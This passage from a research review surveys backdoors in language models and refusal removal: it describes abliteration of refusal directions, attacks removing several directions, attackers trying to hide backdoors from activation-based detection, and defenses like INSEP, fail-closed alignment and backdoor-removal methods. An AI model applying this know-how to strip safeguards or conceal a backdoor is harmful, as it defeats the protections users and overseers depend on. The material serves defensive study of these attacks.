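| Backdoor | Triggered prompts | Similar prompts | Ranking | Random ranking |
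|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quote for obsessed fans | 204.3 | 3.7 | 0.78 | 0.18 |
| Sexist replies to racist prompts | 10.4 | 0.5 | 0.73 | 0.28 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 7.7 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.28 |
| Slanted policy advice for federal staff | 7.0 | 3.7 | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Hostile message after a fixed marker | 14.9 | 6.1 | 0.40 | 0.17 |
| Harmful answers after lines of Shakespeare | 205.1 | 33.2 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
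| Harmful answers after a fixed suffix (first model) | 64.6 | 8.2 | 0.85 | 0.31 |
| Harmful answers after a fixed suffix (second model) | 95.1 | 5.9 | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Every backdoor stood out clearly when the trigger was present. The rankings better indicate what an auditor without the trigger would see, and they vary more between backdoors. They may also somewhat overstate how visible the backdoors would be to that auditor, since Haselhorst and colleagues made sure that a few groups were close to the triggers.

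The high rankings for the two suffix models need careful interpretation. An arbitrary suffix has no related topics, so the method can't lead an auditor to it and can only show that the model handles harmful requests unusually. Even that is uncertain here, because the reference model started from a model with different safety training, and two such models would handle harmful requests differently even without a backdoor.

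Haselhorst and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew about the method and tried to keep the suspect model's activations close to a clean model's. The Harry Potter backdoor had originally worked on every triggered prompt and no others, and ordinary Harry Potter prompts had ranked first among the 518 groups. Across six attempts to hide it, the backdoor worked on only 13% to 48% of triggered prompts and sometimes activated when it shouldn't. The Harry Potter group fell to between 9th and 86th place. The attempt that hid the backdoor best also weakened it most, to a 13% success rate.

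This is encouraging, but it covers only one backdoor and one style of attack, and Haselhorst and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. The method also needs a trustworthy public model to start from and a new round of training for each suspect model, and they tested it only on models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

Directional ablation requires prompts that activate the backdoor, and the highest-scoring groups in the ranking could help a defender find them. The groups alone may not be enough, because prompts that merely mention Harry Potter don't produce the Voldemort quote. A direction estimated from them might capture the topic and miss the mechanism that activates the backdoor.

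## Can a behavior be trained to survive directional ablation?

The fullest evidence comes from work on refusal, where, unlike with backdoors, the developer wants the behavior to survive and the attacker deletes the refusal direction. If developers can train refusal to survive this, someone who plants a backdoor might be able to protect it with similar training.

### Abliteration

Abliteration permanently removes a chat model's refusal direction from its weights. The attacker estimates the direction from harmful and harmless requests, then applies weight orthogonalization, as a backdoor defender would with triggered and clean inputs. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (Young, 2026) reports that this takes a few hundred prompts and a single GPU. Free tools automate the work, and people have published many abliterated models on Hugging Face. A developer who has released a model's weights can't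 monitor or revoke their use, so any protection has to be in the weights.

Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, measured how much directional ablation reduces refusal in three small chat models. Llama-2-7B refused all of their harmful test questions before the edit and 20.7% after it. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell only from 47.5 to 46.8. Two Qwen2.5 models refused about 93% of the questions before the edit and about 14% after it.

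### Longer refusals

Abu Shairah and colleagues suspected that refusal is easy to remove because chat models nearly always refuse in the same short, formulaic way. They had GPT-4o write longer refusals to about 4,300 harmful prompts. Each gives a neutral overview of the topic, then declines to help and explains why. They fine-tuned the three models on these refusals together with ordinary instructions and answers.

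After abliteration, the retrained models still refused 91% to 97% of the harmful questions. The simulated attacker tried every candidate direction and, among those that left at least 70% of responses coherent, kept the one that reduced refusal most. Abliteration also damaged these models more than the originals. Two of the three retrained models lost about five points on MMLU, while no original model lost more than two.

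Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many directions. The timing of the refusal could also explain the result. All the candidate directions came from prompt tokens. A model that opens with a neutral overview doesn't decline until later, so its activations at those tokens may contain less of the decision to refuse. Kim and colleagues found that whether ablation removes a backdoor can depend on which tokens are used, and an attacker who estimated the direction from response tokens might also do better here.

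### Rehearsing the attack during training

Other developers simulate ablation during training. Refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT) deletes the refusal direction from the activations and trains the model to refuse anyway. DeepRefusal deletes it at randomly chosen layers and tokens. Young cites published results in which ReFAT cut ablation's success rate on Llama-3-8B from 53% to 10%, and DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95%.

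Other researchers have had less success with ReFAT. Coalson and Hong (2026) left it out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because they could not reliably reproduce its results. When Brugere and colleagues trained eight models with it, three of their four weight-editing attacks produced more harmful answers on those models than on undefended ones. DeepRefusal did better in Coalson and Hong's tests, though its protection varied a lot between models.

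Both methods protect the model against the loss of one direction at a time. Training could make the model rely on a different direction, which an attacker might find by estimating the direction again after training.

### INSEP: making the direction hard to estimate

INSEP, the method of Brugere and colleagues, targets the estimate itself by making harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the difference in means. Let $U$ be a set of harmful prompts, $S$ a set of harmless ones, and $p(x) = h(x) \cdot r$ the component of an activation along the estimated refusal direction. The separability at a layer is

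$$d = \frac{\big(\mathbb{E}_U[p] - \mathbb{E}_S[p]\big)^2}{\text{Var}_U[p] + \text{Var}_S[p]}.$$

Suppose the component averages 6 on harmful prompts and 2 on harmless ones, with a variance of 1 in each group. Then $d$ is $4^2/2 = 8$. Dividing every activation by ten leaves $d$ at 8, because the squared gap and the variances shrink by the same factor. To lower $d$, the model therefore has to bring the averages together or spread each group out. Training recomputes $r$ as the model changes and concentrates on the prompts that are easiest to separate at the time.

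On its own, this objective would let the model lose its ability to refuse. INSEP therefore also trains the model to reproduce its original refusals of harmful prompts and its original answers to harmless ones. Another term trains it to refuse even when its response begins with an agreeable phrase such as "Sure, here is".

Brugere and colleagues retrained Qwen2.5-7B, leaving out one of these terms at a time. They measured harm with a classifier that scores, from 0 to 1, how far a response complies with a harmful request. Without the separability term, the harm score after plain ablation rose from 0.05 to 0.38. Without the term that preserves ordinary answers, the harm score stayed low, but only 59% of the model's responses were coherent.

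The main tests used eight chat models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and four attacks that edit the weights:

- Plain ablation removes the difference in means.
- Affine concept editing (ACE) removes the same direction with an offset, so the component doesn't simply become zero.
- SOM ablation removes several directions found with a self-organizing map, a method explained below.
- Heretic is an automated tool that searches for the best layer, strength and number of directions.

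The table gives the average harm score over the eight models after each attack. ART is another method that trains refusal to survive the loss of a direction.

| Defense | Plain ablation | ACE | SOM | Heretic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.455 | 0.462 | 0.418 | 0.820 |
| INSEP | 0.080 | 0.104 | 0.113 | 0.081 |
| ART | 0.368 | 0.386 | 0.351 | 0.371 |
| ReFAT | 0.643 | 0.563 | 0.518 | 0.704 |

INSEP reduced harm by about three quarters or more under every attack. Results varied by model, and Heretic still reached a harm score of 0.17 on Qwen2.5-7B. INSEP mostly did little damage to ordinary use, although the protected version of Phi-4 refused about 22% of harmless prompts in tests designed to provoke needless refusals. Brugere and colleagues checked for such damage because a broken model also gets a low harm score. For example, a competing defense, AMRA, scored 0.007 on Gemma-2-2B, but only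 17% of that model's responses addressed the question.

### Separable, but not removable

INSEP leaves harmful and harmless prompts distinguishable. On Llama-3.2-1B, the AUROC along the difference in means fell from 0.997 to 0.488, which is no better than guessing. But a linear classifier that accounted for the covariance of the activations still found a direction with an AUROC of 0.999.

Deleting that second direction didn't help the attacker. The harm score was 0.036, compared with 0.032 after deleting the difference in means. Even in the original model, deleting the second direction gave a harm score of 0.40, compared with 0.54 for the difference in means, although the second direction separates the prompts better. Brugere and colleagues found that it already separates them at the first layer, before the model has done the processing that leads to refusal. It probably reflects what the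 prompts are about and has little to do with the decision to refuse.

A behavior can therefore survive ablation while a simple detector still works perfectly. The attacker could also tell from two measurements that the estimated direction is unreliable. In the middle layers of Llama-3.2-1B, the length of the difference in means fell from 2.37 to 0.22, and directions estimated from separate sets of prompts had an average cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with 0.99 in the original model. These measurements would not show which direction to delete instead.

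The protection is narrower than the averages suggest. INSEP reduces separability only at the last token of the prompt. When attackers could also use the four tokens before it, their worst-case harm score on Llama-3.2-1B was 0.33, compared with 0.80 for the undefended model. Extending the training to all five tokens lowered the defended model's score to 0.13. INSEP also gave no real protection against retraining. After a short round of fine-tuning on harmful examples, the harm score was 0.72 with the defense and 0.73 without it. Brugere and colleagues did not test attackers who use optimization to search the defended model for a new direction.

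### Fail-closed alignment: building backup mechanisms

In security engineering, a system fails closed if it denies access when part of it breaks. By this standard, ordinary chat models fail open, because the loss of one direction can make them comply with harmful requests. Coalson and Hong try to give the model several ways to refuse, so that it still refuses when some of them stop working. Their training repeats three steps:

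1. Find a direction that causes refusal when added to the activations and prevents it when deleted.
2. Delete this direction and all those from earlier rounds while the model processes harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse these prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to ordinary prompts close to the original model's.

Let the columns of $Q_k$ be unit vectors at right angles to each other that span the first $k$ directions. The second step replaces each activation with

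$$h' = h - Q_k Q_k^{\top} h.$$

This is directional ablation with $k$ directions instead of one. Under ReFAT and DeepRefusal, a model can return to a direction it used earlier. Here all the earlier directions are ablated, so training has to produce another mechanism each time.

Coalson and Hong's main result concerns jailbreaks. Across five models and six kinds of jailbreak, their defense reduced the average ASR (here, the share of harmful requests that the model answers harmfully) from about 28% to 1.6%. The best competing defense scored 2.1%, and the difference between the two defenses could be due to chance. The attackers changed only the prompt, not the model. The result has some bearing on ablation because all six jailbreaks reduced the activations' alignment with the refusal direction, by up to 83%, but a defense can withstand a weakened refusal signal more easily than a deleted one.

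To test this directly, they estimated a refusal direction in each finished model, deleted it, and sent the model plain harmful requests. They ran the test with two directions, one computed as a difference in means and the other found by optimization. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) in percent.

| Model | Direction deleted | No defense | DeepRefusal | Fail-closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
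| Llama-2-7B | Difference in means | 66.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| Llama-2-7B | Optimized | 63.5 | 2.5 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Difference in means | 92.0 | 16.0 | 0.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | Optimized | 93.0 | 37.5 | 17.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Difference in means | 91.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Optimized | 93.0 | 22.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Difference in means | 60.0 | 9.0 | 0.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Optimized | 44.0 | 6.5 | 0.0 |

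The fail-closed models averaged 2.5%, compared with about 75% for the undefended ones. But explicit backups may not be necessary, since models trained with CAT averaged 5.5%. CAT is a kind of adversarial training that disturbs the numerical representation of the prompt and never deletes a direction, so a developer can make refusal resistant to ablation without intending to.

Coalson and Hong also deleted the directions found during training, one after another, from Llama-3-8B. After all ten were deleted, the ASR had risen only from 0% to 1%. They repeated the test on a version whose training had deleted only the newest direction in each round. That version also had several directions that could cause refusal, but its ASR rose to 97%. Having several refusal directions is therefore not enough, because the model also has to be able to refuse using one when the others are deleted.

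The model seems to have learned fewer than ten independent refusal directions. Only five of the ten reduced its compliance to below 80% when added to harmless prompts. The last five were hardly active on harmful prompts, and Coalson and Hong suspect that the later rounds taught the model nonlinear mechanisms that a single direction can't capture.

The Llama-3-8B results also show why the attacker should search the finished model. Deleting one newly optimized direction produced an ASR of 17%, far more than deleting all ten directions used in training. Repeatedly finding and deleting new directions would be an even harder test.

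### Removing several directions

Piras, Mura and colleagues (2025), in *SOM Directions are Better than One*, developed an attack for models whose refusal doesn't lie along one direction. They replace the average of the harmful activations with a self-organizing map (SOM), a grid of points that training spreads over the data. Each time the algorithm draws an activation $x$, it moves every grid point $w_i$ part of the way toward it:

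$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\, \theta_i(x)\,(x - w_i).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and $\theta_i(x)$ is largest for the grid point nearest to $x$ and smaller for points farther away on the grid. The points come to cover different regions of the harmful activations. Subtracting the harmless average from each point gives a set of candidate directions, and an automated search then looks for the combination whose removal works best. With a single grid point, the method is approximately the ordinary difference in means.

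Piras and colleagues found that removing up to seven directions produced a higher attack success rate (ASR) than removing one on all eight models they tested. The ASR rose from 15% to 88% on Llama-3-8B, from 39% to 96% on Gemma-2-9B, and from 0% to 59% on Llama-2-7B. The 0% baseline may be too low, since the paper that introduced refusal directions reported 22.6%, which Piras and colleagues could not reproduce. Many of the chosen directions were similar to one another, which suggests that they describe parts of one curved region more than separate mechanisms.

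Only one of the eight models, a version of Mistral-7B, had a dedicated defense. It was trained to divert its internal processing when it starts to produce harmful content. Removing one direction gave an attack success rate of 5%, and removing five gave 26%. Removing six or seven gave less than 26%, so removing more directions doesn't always help the attack.

Using several directions also had a less clear advantage in the tests by Brugere and colleagues. On undefended models, their version of SOM ablation scored slightly lower than plain ablation (0.418 compared with 0.455). It was the strongest attack on INSEP for four of the eight models, but its average harm score there was only 0.113. Local averages therefore recover some of what the overall average misses under INSEP, but not enough to undo the defense.

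### Matching the covariance as well

A further attack, optimal-transport ablation, also uses the spread of the activations. According to Brugere and colleagues, it can remove refusal where a method based only on averages leaves some of it recoverable. In one dimension, with averages $\mu_U$ and $\mu_S$ and standard deviations $\sigma_U$ and $\sigma_S$ for harmful and harmless prompts, the standard formula is

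$$h' = \mu_S + \frac{\sigma_S}{\sigma_U}(h - \mu_U).$$

If harmful activations average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, and harmless ones average 1 with a standard deviation of 1, the formula moves an activation of 8 to 2. The activation stays one standard deviation above the average, but the average is now that of the harmless activations. In multiple dimensions, a matrix replaces the ratio $\sigma_S/\sigma_U$, and the transformed harmful activations have the same average and covariance as the harmless ones.

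This could matter for a backdoor whose average shift is zero. In the earlier example where the trigger reversed the sign of one number, clean and triggered activations had equal averages but different covariances. Matching the covariances would still not guarantee a correct repair, because a triggered input's transformed activation could end up near the activation of the wrong clean input.

INSEP changes the averages and spread along one direction, so it may leave differences in covariance that this method could use. Neither Young nor Brugere and colleagues tested the method, and Young found no public code for it.

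### Are newer models harder to abliterate?

If developers had started using defenses like these, newer models should be harder to abliterate. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each with an older and a newer release. He edited each model with three or four methods that delete directions and with Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA). ARA adjusts selected weight matrices, without estimating a direction, so that their outputs for harmful prompts resemble those for harmless ones while their outputs for harmless prompts stay the same.

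Young then gave the edited models 972 harmful prompts and had an automatic judge count the refusals. The table shows the newer model's refusal rate minus the older model's, in percentage points, after the same kind of edit.

| Pair | Direction-based methods | ARA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3.8-27B | +10.7 | +34.4 |
| Gemma-2-27B and Gemma-4-31B | +4.7 | −26.0 |
| OLMo-2-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B | +36.9 | −2.5 |
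| Mistral-Small-2409 and Mistral-Small-3.2 | −1.2 | −0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3.5-4B | +17.3 | +14.2 |

There was no general trend. Young ran the search only once per method on the larger models, and the results of such searches vary. After he allowed for that variation in two ways, only the OLMo increase for direction-based methods stood out both times.

The OLMo pair is also the most informative for this question. The two original models refused 83% and 84% of the prompts. After direction-based edits, the newer model still refused 42% to 68%, while the older one refused 4% to 34%. But ARA reduced the newer model's refusal rate to 11%, and an abliterated copy published by someone else refused only 0.7%. Refusal in the newer model therefore resisted some ways of deleting a direction, but could still be almost entirely removed.

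Young's experiment can't show whether training caused this resistance. Some of the models rescale each layer's output before adding it to the residual stream, which lets part of a deleted direction return. Correcting one method for this rescaling lowered refusal by 20 points in Gemma-4-31B and by 7.5 points in Olmo-3.1-32B. So a behavior can seem to survive ablation because the edit was incomplete. A backdoor defender should check that the component along the direction is gone.

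### From refusal to backdoors

A limited literature search found no direct test of directional ablation on a backdoor trained to resist it. In the most closely related work, Tan and Shokri's backdoors survived pruning, while Yang and colleagues removed backdoors by deleting directions even when the attackers had prepared for it.

The mathematics of ablation is the same for a backdoor as for refusal. An attacker who runs the training could therefore pursue the same two goals as INSEP and fail-closed alignment, making the direction hard for the defender to estimate and keeping the behavior from depending on any one direction. The attacker would even have an advantage over a developer protecting refusal, who has to guess which prompts someone will use to estimate the direction. The attacker knows the trigger, and so knows roughly which two groups of prompts the defender will compare.

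There is much weaker evidence that an attacker who can only contribute data could train a behavior to survive directional ablation. INSEP and fail-closed alignment both change the training objective. Extended refusals need only new training examples, but they probably work because the responses are long, varied and slow to reach the refusal. A backdoor that inserts one fixed line of code has a short, uniform output, more like the formulaic refusals that were easy to remove.

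Matched inputs, meaning the same prompt with and without the trigger, also help a backdoor defender in a way that has no close equivalent for refusal. Suppose activations vary along some direction with a standard deviation of 10, and the trigger always adds 1. INSEP's measure gives $1^2/(100 + 100) = 0.005$, so the groups overlap almost completely. But a defender who compares matched inputs sees a shift of exactly 1 every time, so spreading the groups out doesn't protect the attacker. The attacker would have to make the average shift very small, or make the behavior independent of it.

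A backdoor's narrowness could make it either harder or easier to train the backdoor to survive ablation. Refusal has to cover thousands of kinds of request, including ones the developer never thought of, and this variety may make it easier for a model to learn several mechanisms. A backdoor may need to recognize only one phrase and produce one response. The model then has less variety from which to learn independent mechanisms, and they all have to produce the same output, which may give the defender one place to intervene. But a fixed phrase is simple to recognize, so a model might easily learn several ways to detect it. The fail-closed results don't settle this because Coalson and Hong tested only refusal.

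A backdoor attacker also wants the model to pass inspection, whereas a developer protecting refusal can do so openly. Unusual activations, such as a very short and unstable difference in means, are therefore a risk for the attacker but don't matter to the developer. Attempts to hide backdoors in language models have often made the backdoors less reliable, and training them to resist ablation could reduce their reliability further.

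But the attacker can also accept a much lower rate of survival. A safety developer would consider refusal lost if it worked on only a fifth of harmful requests, but a backdoor that still worked on a fifth of triggered prompts could be quite useful to an attacker, especially one who can try again. The fail-closed models' worst case of 17% would be a good result for the developer, while the same figure would mean failure for someone trying to remove a backdoor.

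## What can remove a backdoor when one direction is not enough?

A defender who can't find the right direction to delete can retrain the model instead. Retraining works best on prompts that contain the trigger, which the defender may not know. Some recent methods therefore plant another backdoor, with a trigger the defender chooses, and then remove it. These methods work if removing the planted backdoor also removes the attacker's.

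### Planting backdoors in order to remove them

Locphylax, the method that Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Backdoor Collapse*, plants two backdoors. The defender trains the suspect model to reply "What can I say" whenever a prompt contains either of two chosen phrases, and to answer all other prompts normally. A penalty also pulls the last-layer activations for the two phrases together. If $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$ are the average activations for the two phrases, the penalty on an activation $h$ from either group is

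$$\|h - \mu_1\|^2 + \|h - \mu_2\|^2.$$

The defender then retrains the model to respond normally to both phrases.

The attacker's trigger never appears in this training. But Lin and colleagues found that planting the new backdoors tended to overwrite the old one, so that the attacker's trigger also produced the planted reply. Correcting that reply for the planted triggers then corrects it for the attacker's trigger too. To find the cause, they disabled single attention heads in one Qwen model, in the layer that mattered most to the attacker's backdoor. Before planting, this was layer 18, and disabling a head there lowered the attack success rate (ASR) by about 40%. Afterward it was layer 4, which the planted backdoors also used, and disabling one head there lowered the ASR by 94% on average. The attacker's backdoor had apparently come to depend on the same components as the planted ones.

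The main test used models fine-tuned to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. The trigger was a word, a short phrase or a passage of Shakespeare, and the attack success rate (ASR) was between 88% and 100% before any defense. The table shows the ASR after each defense, averaged over the three triggers. Fine-mixing blends the suspect model's weights with those of a clean model before fine-tuning.

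| Defense | Mistral-7B (%) | Llama-3-8B (%) | Qwen2.5-7B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean fine-tuning | 41.5 | 90.3 | 89.6 |
| Fine-mixing | 18.7 | 27.5 | 9.4 |
| Locphylax | 5.9 | 2.9 | 4.4 |

Locphylax reduced the attack success rate to an average of 4.41% across the three models and 9.2% in the worst case, without lowering average accuracy on clean reviews. The rate was at most 8.25% for backdoors that attackers planted by editing weights or through reinforcement learning from human feedback.

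In one test, which Lin and colleagues describe as adaptive, the attacker's model refused first and then gave the harmful answer. Locphylax reduced the ASR to zero on both models tested, but the test had only 26 examples, and three of the four competing defenses also reached zero on one of the models. Moving the harmful text later in the reply doesn't interfere with the merging of the backdoors, so the attack wasn't really designed to defeat Locphylax. The method grew out of the observation that triggered inputs form a separate cluster in the last layer, which is another instance of latent separability. None of the tests included a backdoor built to prevent this separation.

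### Does the planted backdoor have to match the attacker's?

*Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single planted backdoor and no penalty on activations. The defender has to know what the attacker's backdoor makes the model do. If it makes the model comply with harmful requests, for example, the defender plants a backdoor with the same effect and a known trigger, then trains the model to refuse harmful requests that contain the known trigger.

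They chose this approach after comparing how different triggers change a model's activations. For each trigger, they computed the difference in mean activations between the same prompts with and without it. In the middle and later layers, the differences for two triggers of the same type had a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 1.0. For triggers of different types, such as an inserted word and a writing style, it was often 0.6 to 0.8. Some of this similarity could arise because the outputs are alike. But when an optimized suffix produced similar harmful answers without a backdoor, the two triggers' activation changes were more similar to each other than to the suffix's.

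A similarity of 0.7 would not be enough for directional ablation, because deleting the planted backdoor's direction would leave $\sqrt{1 - 0.7^2}$, or about 71%, of the length of the attacker's average shift. Retraining removed much more. The table shows the ASR before and after the defense for three types of unknown trigger, on 99 harmful requests.

| Model | Random string (%) | Shakespearean style (%) | Sentence structure (%) |
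|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84 → 1 | 93 → 7 | 78 → 2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85 → 1 | 88 → 3 | 75 → 1 |
| Mistral-7B | 78 → 0 | 87 → 1 | 55 → 0 |

Training the Llama models to refuse harmful requests without planting a backdoor left 58%, 88% and 24%, so planting one clearly made a difference. The quality of ordinary answers stayed about the same on Llama and Qwen but fell on Mistral from about 4.6 to 4.1 on a ten-point scale.

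The method barely worked when the planted backdoor had a different purpose from the attacker's. Planting and removing a backdoor that inserts an insult hardly reduced the ASR of one that makes the model comply with harmful requests. This seems to conflict with the results of Locphylax, whose planted reply was unrelated to the attacker's. The order of training may explain the difference. In this test, Iwahana and colleagues trained both backdoors into the model at the same time, so the planted one could not overwrite the attacker's. Locphylax also has a penalty that draws backdoors together, which the simpler method lacks.

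Iwahana and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about the defense. They argue that adapting would be hard because the attacker delivers the model before the defender plants a second backdoor in it, but they acknowledge that an attacker might build a backdoor whose activation changes are unlike those of the planted one.

### Which backdoors disappear together?

Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) studied this question more directly in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*. They put eight backdoors into each of several models, removed one at a time and measured what happened to the other seven. Each trigger was a sequence of three unusual words, and each had a different effect: switching to French, switching to German, making the text positive, making it negative, making it all uppercase, making it all lowercase, or producing the fixed sentence "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE".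 To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on text in which the trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the German backdoor or either letter-case backdoor also suppressed the French one, but removing the "BOB" backdoor left it almost unchanged. The same amount of training on text without triggers had no effect, so ordinary forgetting can't explain the suppression. In Gaperon-8B, whose two language backdoors date from its original pretraining, removing either one also removed the other.

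Backdoors that output a fixed sentence were the exception, and removing any other kind of backdoor left them working nearly every time in all the models. This matters for defenders because a fixed output, such as an inserted line of code, is an obvious thing for an attacker to want. Iwahana and colleagues did remove a backdoor with a fixed output, the insult "You are stupid", but they had planted another backdoor with the same output.

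To explain the pattern, Bouger and colleagues compared how much each removal changes the model. Let $b$ be the backdoor of interest and $b'$ the one that the defender removes. For prompts containing the trigger of $b$, let $d_\ell(b')$ be the average distance that removing $b'$ moves the activation of component $\ell$, an attention head or an MLP. The cross activation shift distance is

$$\sum_\ell \big|\,d_\ell(b') - d_\ell(b)\,\big|.$$

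Suppose a model has two components, and removing the French backdoor moves them by 0.4 and 0.1. Removing the German backdoor moves them by 0.3 and 0.1, so its distance from the French one, the sum of the absolute differences, is 0.1. Removing the "BOB" backdoor moves them by 0 and 0.2, so its distance from the French one is 0.5. Smaller distances went with lower ASR. The average rank correlation was 0.88 to 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models and 0.72 in Gaperon-8B. ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below a threshold, then drop sharply.

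This is suggestive, but the measure compares only the sizes of the changes. Two removals could move every component equally far in different directions, and the distance between them would still be zero. A defender also can't use it to check for an unknown backdoor, because computing $d_\ell(b)$ requires the trigger.

The triggers also looked alike, so part of the transfer may come from the model learning to ignore strings of odd words. That can't explain all of it, because the triggers for the fixed sentences had the same form. Bouger and colleagues did not test an adaptive attacker, though they note that someone could design a backdoor to avoid this transfer.

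### Blocking shared features during training

A defender who controls fine-tuning can try to prevent a backdoor from forming. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with concept ablation fine-tuning, using the five features that their steering experiments had linked to several backdoors. During fine-tuning, the defender removes all five features' directions from the activations at a chosen layer, much as Coalson and Hong did with refusal directions, so training can't use these directions to connect the trigger to the attacker's response. After fine-tuning, the model runs without the ablation. The defender doesn't need to know the trigger or which training examples are poisoned.

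On Qwen3-8B, concept ablation fine-tuning reduced the ASR of a backdoor that makes the model comply with harmful requests to 3%, compared with 95% after ordinary fine-tuning. This was the easier case, because Mahmoud and colleagues had used this type of backdoor to find the features. The method also worked on two types they had not used. The ASR fell from 89% to 2% for unsafe advice triggered by the name of a country, and from 100% to 9% for wrong sentiment labels. Backdoors that make the model refuse harmless requests were harder to prevent, probably because they use the same mechanisms as ordinary refusal. On Gemma-3-4B, the country backdoor was already weak, and the method lowered its ASR only from 32% to 29%.

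Coalson and Hong had the opposite purpose, since they wanted the model to learn other ways to refuse. A model trained on poisoned data with some directions blocked might likewise learn the backdoor through other directions. The low rates on Qwen show this mostly didn't happen there, but the attackers had no reason to encourage it. Mahmoud and colleagues list adaptive attackers among the things still to test.

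### Reading the trigger from the weights

Another option is to find the trigger. The defender can then compare matched inputs with and without it, and doesn't need to assume that different backdoors have anything in common. Khilar found the trigger without running the suspect model, by examining how fine-tuning had changed its weights. Training a model to react to a particular token should change how its early layers respond to that token.

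Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between a weight matrix in the suspect and the same matrix in a trusted reference model. Let $x_k$ be the input that this matrix typically receives for token $k$, measured in the original model. The score for the token is

$$\sigma(k) = \|\Delta W\, x_k\|, \qquad z(k) = \frac{\sigma(k) - \mu(k)}{s(k)},$$

where $\mu(k)$ and $s(k)$ are the mean and standard deviation of $\sigma(k)$ when both models are clean fine-tuned copies. The second step is essential because all fine-tuning tends to change the response to certain tokens. Suppose one token scores 9, where clean models average 8.5 with a standard deviation of 1, and another scores 5, where they average 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5. The first has the larger raw score but a $z$ of only 0.5, while the second has a $z$ of 6.

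The method takes each token's highest $z$ over several early layers and returns the word or word fragment with the highest value. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", it returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens. It identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, SmolLM2-360M and GPT-2-medium. Khilar tested the method on one artificial task, and did not test its final version on any model with more than half a billion parameters.

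The recovered token can also guide removal. In an earlier set of 17 backdoored models, Khilar projected the direction of the top-ranked token out of weights in the first six layers. This reduced the average ASR from 100% to 14%, while a round of clean fine-tuning left it at 99%. On six of the trigger designs, deleting the token from every prompt worked slightly better, leaving an ASR of 5% compared with 10% for the edit. However, the edit also protects users who don't filter their prompts, because it changes the weights themselves.

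The weight changes that reveal the trigger may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method reads to their original values, the ASR was still 97%. Attackers who know how the method works can also defeat it.

*Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) also describes a defense that finds the trigger before removing the backdoor. The models it studies generate text by filling in blanks over several passes instead of writing from left to right. After finding the trigger, the defender trains a copy of the model to answer triggered prompts the way the original answers them without the trigger. This reduced the average ASR from 95% to 1% and barely changed the quality of ordinary answers. When an attacker trained the backdoor to hide the trigger's effect on the output, the backdoor's ASR fell from 82% to 6%. That test covered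 one backdoor in one model, and the attacker was trying to keep the trigger from being found, not to make the backdoor survive the retraining.

### What access each method requires

None of these methods requires the defender to know the attacker's trigger in advance, but they differ in what else they need.

| Method | Attacker's goal | Data | Original model | Control of training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
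| Locphylax | Not needed | Clean examples of the task | Not needed | Not needed |
| Dummy backdoor | Needed | Examples of the bad and the correct behavior | Not needed | Not needed |
| Unlearning a planted backdoor | Not needed, but affects success | Ordinary text | Not needed | Not needed |
| Concept ablation fine-tuning | Not needed | Fine-tuning data, possibly poisoned | Needed, with a sparse autoencoder | Needed |
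| Reading weight changes | Not needed | Data for about five clean fine-tuned copies | Needed | Not needed |
| Trigger search and self-distillation | Not needed | Unlabeled clean prompts | Not needed | Not needed |

"Control of training" here means control over the training in which the backdoor forms. All the methods except reading weight changes involve further or different training, which takes more computing power than ablation.

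### How to test removal fairly

A fair test of directional ablation should give the attacker the whole procedure, including how the defender chooses layers, tokens and the number of directions. The attacker trains and releases a model, and the defender then works on the finished weights. The test should report the ASR both before and after removal, because attempts to evade a defense often weaken the backdoor, and an ASR that stays at 6% is hardly a success for the attacker. It should also report the worst result, not just the average, because a real attacker can choose the kind of backdoor that works best.

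The defender must estimate the direction from the finished model. An attacker will have trained against some estimate of it, so deleting a direction estimated before or during that training proves little. The defender should use matched prompts and estimate the direction separately for different layers, tokens and kinds of prompt. After each edit, they should estimate it again at later layers to catch any new difference in means.

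The defender should also measure the ASR as they delete more directions, starting with one and continuing until the model stops working properly. A sharp fall after the first direction means the backdoor depended on it. A gradual fall suggests several mechanisms, or a signal spread over a curved region. If the ASR stays high until ordinary answers break down, ablation has failed. The defender should compare each result with the effect of deleting random directions, because any edit can disrupt a backdoor somewhat. In Khilar's tests, an edit based on a random token lowered the ASR from 100% to 65%.

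Clean performance includes the model's general ability, its accuracy on the target class and its refusals of harmful requests. The test should also check what the repaired model does when the trigger is present, because the ASR counts only the response that the attacker wanted. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (Chapagain, Hamdi and Boubrahimi, 2026) gives an example from text classifiers, where methods that train a model to avoid the attacker's label on triggered inputs can leave a trigger that still works but causes the model to predict a different label.

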